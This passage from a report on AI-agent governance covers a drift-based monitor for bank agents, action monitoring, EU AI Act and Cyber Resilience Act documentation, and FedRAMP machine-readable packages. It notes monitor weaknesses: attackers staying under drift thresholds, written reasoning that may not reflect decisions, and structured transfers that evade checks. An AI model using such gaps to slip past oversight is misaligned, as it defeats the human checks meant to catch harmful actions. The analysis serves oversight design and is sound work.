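*D* is 0 if the averages point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Even an agent whose behavior hasn't changed won't score exactly 0, because both averages come from limited samples. To measure how much difference chance alone produces, the program draws 500 runs at random from a Tier 1 agent's validation set, allowing repeats, then separately draws another 100. It calculates *D* between the two averages and repeats the process 1,000 times. The threshold is the value exceeded by only 5% of the results for Tier 1, 1% for Tier 2 and 10% for Tier 3.

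The samples used to set the threshold must match the sizes of those compared in live use. A simpler method splits the 500 validation runs into two halves and compares them. Chance differences grow roughly in line with 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes. That sum is 0.008 for two halves of 250 and 0.012 for the live sizes of 500 and 100. The simpler method therefore sets the threshold about a third too low, and in the paper's simulation it flagged healthy Tier 1 agents about 90% of the time.

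If the drift exceeds the threshold but is no more than 1.5 times as large, a person reads some of the agent's recent reasoning while the agent keeps running. With a threshold of 0.02, this applies to drift between 0.02 and 0.03. If the drift is larger, or if the reviewer hasn't settled a Tier 1 case within two days, the program quarantines the agent and blocks everything downstream, and the agent must pass validation again.

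Only the human reviewer can tell a legitimate change from an unintended one, because the formula measures only how large a change is. An agent that correctly adapts to a new kind of loan could drift past 0.03 and go straight into quarantine, while a single harmful transfer among 100 ordinary runs would hardly move the average. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that an attacker who knows the baseline might stay below the threshold, and that written reasoning may not reflect what produced a decision. The method also can't detect a new tool until the agent's reasoning changes.

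Monitoring actions avoids relying on written reasoning. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose comparing an agent's tool calls and transaction outcomes with those from a reference period. Their system also looks for suspicious sequences, such as five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination that would each look normal alone. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet measured how well the system works.

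A new version of the underlying model makes the old baseline useless, so Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent until it has a new baseline. If all 17 agents in their example used the same model, one update would take them all offline and require at least 3,550 new validation runs, with people checking 355 of those runs.

### A simulation, not a bank

All the results in *Recursive Governance* come from a simulation with no language model and no bank data. Narayanan and Nagaraj invented the 17 agents and the 15 connections between them, then forced the trading agent to fail. The program blocked the expected six agents and left the other ten running. This confirms that the software follows the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule would reduce losses.

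The drift test used random vectors in place of reasoning, with those of the seven failed or blocked agents deliberately shifted. The monitor marked all seven for quarantine and none of the other ten. But the drift was large, between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold, so the test didn't cover subtle changes. The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence, because even if every threshold worked exactly as intended, ten healthy agents from these tiers would have about a 45% chance of producing at least one.

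Real work at a bank also changes with the market and the season, and the calibration doesn't allow for this, which could cause more false alarms. The simulation doesn't show whether drift in reasoning predicts harmful actions, whether configuration files would match the running agents, or how often a bank would have to stop agents that were working properly.

### What banks and supervisors have reported

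A bank that runs such an inventory could help answer these questions, but no bank, supervisor or insurer appears to have published an agent inventory or dependency graph. The closest accounts cover who is responsible for agents. In Evident's *Rise of AI managers*, the chief information officer of the US bank BNY says every "digital employee" there has a human manager. The Canadian bank BMO counts how many agents each employee uses. A named manager gives an investigator someone to ask, but neither practice records which agents depend on one another.

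BNY may be well placed to build a graph because it has a single AI platform, Eliza, which has powered more than 160 AI products in live use, according to *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* by the analyst firm Forrester. Forrester considers minimal access rights and a log of every action essential for a bank of BNY's importance. If the logs identify both the calling agent and the agent it calls, BNY could generate the graph's connections from the logs instead of relying on developers to declare them.

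Supervisors' reports suggest that many institutions have more basic problems. Australia's financial supervisor, APRA (2026), examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. In April, it warned that governance and risk management were not keeping pace with the scale, speed and complexity of AI adoption.

In the United States, the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine bank examinations (Tolomia, 2026, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Examiners could compare a bank's inventory with its logs during these examinations, but findings about individual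 banks are normally confidential, so outside researchers may never learn how well the two match.

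## The EU AI Act and FedRAMP: governments that ask for system descriptions

US bank supervisors largely let each bank decide what its inventory contains. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further and lists what the supplier of a high-risk AI system must document about how the system works. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has spent about ten years trying to get machine-readable descriptions of those services.

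### What the AI Act requires

High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI safety components in products that the EU already regulates. The office assistant wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but a version that read job applications and ranked the candidates would.

The supplier of this hiring assistant would have to write technical documentation before selling it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page reproduces the Act's list of what that documentation must contain. Two items come close to a connection graph. The supplier must describe the system's architecture, including "how software components build on or feed into each other". It must also describe how the system interacts, or can be used to interact, with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. The phrase "can be used to" matters for agents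 because it covers connections that nobody has used yet.

Annex IV also covers human oversight, cybersecurity measures and changes over the system's lifetime, so an approval gate should appear somewhere in the file. But Annex IV has no item for credentials. The supplier could describe the `search_files` tool correctly without stating how much of the shared drive it can read. The supplier might not know, since the customer usually sets up that access after the sale.

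None of this has to be machine-readable. A supplier can comply with prose and drawings in a PDF, and a regulator who wanted to compute what untrusted text can reach would first have to build a graph of the system from them by hand.

Article 11 also requires the supplier to keep the documentation up to date, but it sets no interval for updates. A supplier may not notice when a remote MCP server adds a tool.

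Article 12 separately requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system operates. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include details such as the database searched and the people who verified the result. The hiring assistant's supplier would have to decide whether these purposes require recording each tool's arguments and each approval, both of which an investigator would want.

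The Act is more specific about how long to keep records. Suppliers and the organisations that use their systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suppliers must keep the documentation for ten years. The office assistant saved the misleading note on 1 June, so the six-month rule would have required the record of it to be kept until at least December.

National authorities can demand the documentation, and so can the outside certifier if the Act requires a system to have one. Customers receive instructions for use instead, and the public sees only a short registration entry. The hiring company would therefore decide which credentials to give the assistant without having a right to see the architecture description.

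### When the duties apply

Suppliers don't have to do any of this yet. The duties for uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July and also simplifies the documentation duties of small and medium-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

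| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

If a system is already on the market when the duties take effect, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Some existing agents may therefore never need an Annex IV file.

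The lawmakers wanted more time partly because the harmonised standards were late. These standards translate the Act's general duties into detailed technical requirements, and a supplier that follows them is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. In May, a text from the Council of the EU (2026) still referred to their "delayed preparation". PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the postponement is meant to ensure that standards and other support are in place before the duties apply. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

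Annex IV doesn't specify whether an architecture description can show a single box labelled "email service" or must list every tool behind it. National guidance can help until a harmonised standard is available. For example, the *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains how to structure and retain the file. But following one country's guidance doesn't give a supplier the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

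### The Cyber Resilience Act's bill of materials

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, does require a machine-readable format. Also adopted in 2024, it covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers of these products must draw up a software bill of materials in a "commonly used and machine-readable format". CycloneDX and SPDX both qualify. As adopted, the law applies this duty from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's first date for high-risk systems.

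The bill has to cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, the components that the product uses directly. The office assistant's bill would list the MCP library but not necessarily the packages that the library depends on. Like other SBOMs, it could also leave out tools and permissions. The manufacturer doesn't have to publish the bill, but authorities can request it. Many services that run only in the cloud fall outside this law, so an assistant that employees use through a browser might not need a bill.

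EU law will thus require a format for the list of software parts. It will also require a description of how an AI system's parts connect, but that description won't have to be machine-readable. Although neither law requires it, a supplier could meet both duties with a single file that also records connections and permissions, which its own staff could then query.

### OSCAL and its empty inbox

Through FedRAMP, the US government has promoted a format for system descriptions. A cloud provider that wants federal customers has traditionally written a system security plan explaining in prose how it meets each of several hundred security requirements, called controls. Government reviewers have long doubted such plans. RFC-0024, a FedRAMP proposal from January 2026, describes a 1990 federal review in which reviewers couldn't tell whether agencies' plans were real planning tools or "only artifacts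 produced to satisfy an external submission requirement".

OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, was supposed to replace the prose documents with structured data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed it with FedRAMP from 2016. A provider lists the system's components and links each one to the controls it helps to meet. The numbers come from NIST's catalogue, in which AC-3 is access enforcement and AC-6 is least privilege. An entry for the office assistant might look like this, with identifiers and some other required fields left out:

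```yaml
components:
  - type: software
    title: Mail server for the office assistant
    description: Offers read_mail and send_message.
    control-implementations:
      - source: NIST SP 800-53
        implemented-requirements:
          - control-id: ac-3
            description: The employee approves each message.
          - control-id: ac-6
            description: The credential covers one mailbox.
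```

A program can use such entries to list every component that contributes to AC-6, or to find controls that no component covers. It can also reject a file with a missing field. But the two most important claims are written as ordinary sentences, so the file would still be valid OSCAL if the credential actually covered every mailbox in the company. The format's section for data flows also holds a text description and links to diagrams, so a complete package can still show the connections only in a diagram.

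AWS submitted the first OSCAL security plan to FedRAMP in 2022, and a NIST official quoted by AWS welcomed it as the start of "a new era in cybersecurity". Few others followed. In 2025, FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorisations through its older route, Rev5, and none of the submissions used OSCAL. No formal participant in the first pilot of FedRAMP's newer route used OSCAL to structure its data either.

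Slides by FedRAMP (2024) describe a cycle in which a provider submits a plan, corrects it and submits it again, with each pass taking months. Software that caught errors before submission would have shortened this cycle. But FedRAMP was still building its validation tools in late 2024, and the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) lists a "fresh start" for OSCAL at FedRAMP in 2024 and a shutdown in 2025. A provider that converted its documents early would have been relying on tools that might be discontinued.

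According to FedRAMP, agencies had little reason to buy software that could read machine-readable packages because no packages were available, and providers gained little by supplying them because agencies lacked the software. Sunk costs also made adoption harder. When FedRAMP proposed requiring machine-readable packages for Rev5, most public comments expressed deep concern about complexity after years of investment in a manual process.

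### How the 2026 requirement shrank

The January proposal included ambitious rules to keep system descriptions from going out of date. After a significant change, a provider would have had until the end of the following month to update its package. FedRAMP also wanted diagrams generated directly from system data. Providers that drew them by hand would have received a public warning that the diagrams were "artisanal artifacts and may be unreliable".

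In March, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) relaxed most of this:

| | January proposal | March outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a fully machine-readable package | Every Rev5 provider | Only Class D, the highest-risk class |
| Updates after significant changes | By the end of the next month | Twice a year |
| Diagrams | Preferably generated from system data | Not required |
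| Deadline for existing services | First annual assessment after 30 September 2026 | Annual assessments from November 2027, for Class D |

If a provider gave a cloud-based assistant a tool for sending email just after updating the main description, the description could omit the tool for almost six months. Providers must separately notify agencies of significant changes, which should reduce the harm, but an agency would have to combine those notices with the old package to see the current system.

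Dropping the diagrams is easier to defend. FedRAMP had been asking for a single diagram showing every service and data flow, which is difficult to draw for a large cloud product and even more difficult to read. Providers must still document their data flows, but can now do so at several levels of detail. A list of connections that a program can query is more useful to an overseer than a crowded diagram, although the rules don't guarantee that overseers will get such a list.

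FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that FedRAMP also plans to end existing Rev5 authorisations by 31 December 2028. The Rev5 requirement for comprehensive packages from existing Class D services would therefore last 14 months at most.

Even a strict requirement has little effect if the government approves services that don't meet it. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent years failing to explain fully how its GCC High cloud service protects data as it moves between servers. FedRAMP's reviewers wrote in late 2024 that they lacked confidence in assessing the system's security, but FedRAMP still authorised it.

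### Repeated checks in FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP's newer route, 20x, starts from evidence rather than narrative. It began as a pilot in 2025 and opened to all cloud providers in the summer of 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Providers must show that they achieve the outcomes listed in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026). For example, they must be able to generate real-time inventories automatically from authoritative sources, limit inbound and outbound network traffic, manage configurations with automation, and review them for drift.

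20x packages are also machine-readable, but FedRAMP publishes its own JSON schemas for them instead of requiring OSCAL. A larger change is that someone compares the claims with the system more often. In the pilot phase, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to check machine-based resources at least every seven days and everything else at least every three months. If a setting goes wrong at a random time, a weekly check that tests for it will find the fault after three and a half days on average, while a yearly audit would take about six months.

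FedRAMP's indicators aren't specific to AI agents, but a provider could apply the same approach to the office assistant:

| Claim in the description | Possible automated check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| `search_files` can read one project folder | Read the credential's settings on the shared drive | Salary files that someone saved in that folder |
| The assistant can contact only two servers | Try to connect to other addresses | Data that one of the two servers passes on |
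| The employee approves each message | Request a test message and confirm that it waits | Approvals that the employee gives without reading |
| The mail server offers two tools | Request the current tool list | Code that does more than a tool's description states |

A provider that passed all four checks every week would have far better evidence than one with a well-written plan, but not proof that the assistant was safe.

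Some outcomes are hard to test automatically, such as executive support for security and the effectiveness of staff training, which are both covered by FedRAMP's indicators. According to AWS, the second pilot required automated validation for at least 70% of the indicators, so a provider could rely on documented processes for the rest. Because this threshold counts indicators without weighting them by risk, a provider could automate the easy ones and cover the most dangerous part of its system with only a written explanation.

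Independent assessors are supposed to fill some of these gaps. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), providers in Classes B to D need an assessment at least once a year, and the assessor must confirm that the measures in place match the documented ones. FedRAMP tells assessors to examine the measures themselves, including code where appropriate, and not to "simply review documentation or screenshots". In its example, a provider shows that its firewall has rules to block traffic, then that the firewall actually blocks it.

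Dudley and Burke point out that the assessors have a conflict of interest, since the companies they assess hire and pay them. FedRAMP (2026) reports in its review of the second pilot that assessors were also unsure how deep and broad their testing should be. It found that reviews went faster when providers used consistent data schemas and defined exactly what would make a check fail, and when the assessor had reviewed the code of the checks. Reviewing that code should be routine, because a badly written check can report success every week even if the system doesn't meet the requirement.

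### What providers have submitted so far

The pilots attracted more interest than OSCAL had, but the numbers are small. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete packages, 13 of which FedRAMP had reviewed by the end of the phase. Their quality ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing". The second pilot received 14 qualifying submissions. Providers may have been drawn partly by no longer needing a federal agency to sponsor them, so the type of evidence may not fully explain the greater interest.

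AI companies are prominent among the early participants. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the first company to receive full Class C certification, roughly the old "moderate" level. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a pilot certification in the same class. By early November, seven services had the entry-level Class A certification and nearly 100 products had begun the process. FedRAMP considers the approach a success, but its reviews of the pilots give no figures for how often the automated checks missed a fault or reported a false one.

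The new rules also require something close to a connection list. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires providers to document the information flows of every resource in the service. They must also document how and why they use each third-party resource that could affect federal data, and how they limit the risk. A remote MCP server that handled an agency's mail would presumably be such a resource. But software that an agency installs and runs on its own machines is outside FedRAMP's scope, which could exclude an agent on an employee's laptop even if the model it uses runs in a certified cloud.

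### Cost, secrecy and security

The objection about cost has the best evidence, since FedRAMP changed its plans because of it. FedRAMP also declined to build the software that providers would need, which it estimated would take several years and at least three to five times its budget, so providers have to buy or build it themselves. The first pilot showed that they also need to involve their engineers heavily, as well as their compliance staff.

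Supporters of machine-readable descriptions can reply that much of this cost comes from converting old documents, and that a company that generates its description from code and settings will spend less on each update. This is plausible for agents, since AgentFlow typically analyses a project in seconds. However, FedRAMP's reviews of the pilots don't include the cost figures needed to tell when the savings exceed the initial expense. The EU responds to the cost by asking less of smaller companies. This is fair to them, but a company's size is a poor guide to risk, since a company with five employees can sell an agent that makes payments.

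Suppliers also worry about trade secrets. An architecture description may reveal which models a product uses and how its agents divide the work, which a competitor could copy. The usual remedy is to restrict who sees the description, and the AI Act requires authorities to keep such information confidential. A supplier can also often describe a connection without revealing what makes the product valuable. For example, an overseer needs to know that an agent can send mail, but often needs only a hash of its prompt rather than the text.

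Restricted access also has a drawback, because customers and outside researchers can't find errors in a file they can't see. FedRAMP's public marketplace is one possible compromise. According to FedRAMP (2026), the marketplace's product pages have, since 2 November, listed the third-party resources within each service's scope and how the provider uses them. Customers can see who else might handle their data, while the more detailed evidence stays in a package with controlled access.

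The most serious objection is that a full system map would help attackers. If the map is machine-readable, an attacker can run the same reachability computation as an overseer. A government archive with maps of hundreds of systems would be a better target than any single map.

Defenders of such maps reply that attackers can often discover a system's connections by probing it, whereas the people responsible for it may not know them all. Hiding the map also doesn't close any of the paths on it. This is a good argument for making the map, but not for publishing it or collecting every map in one place. Under the AI Act, the documentation normally stays with the supplier until an authority requests it. FedRAMP is moving from a central repository to systems that providers run themselves, which avoids a single target but leaves each provider to protect its own map. A company should guard the map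 as carefully as its credentials and keep it out of any folder that its own agents can search.
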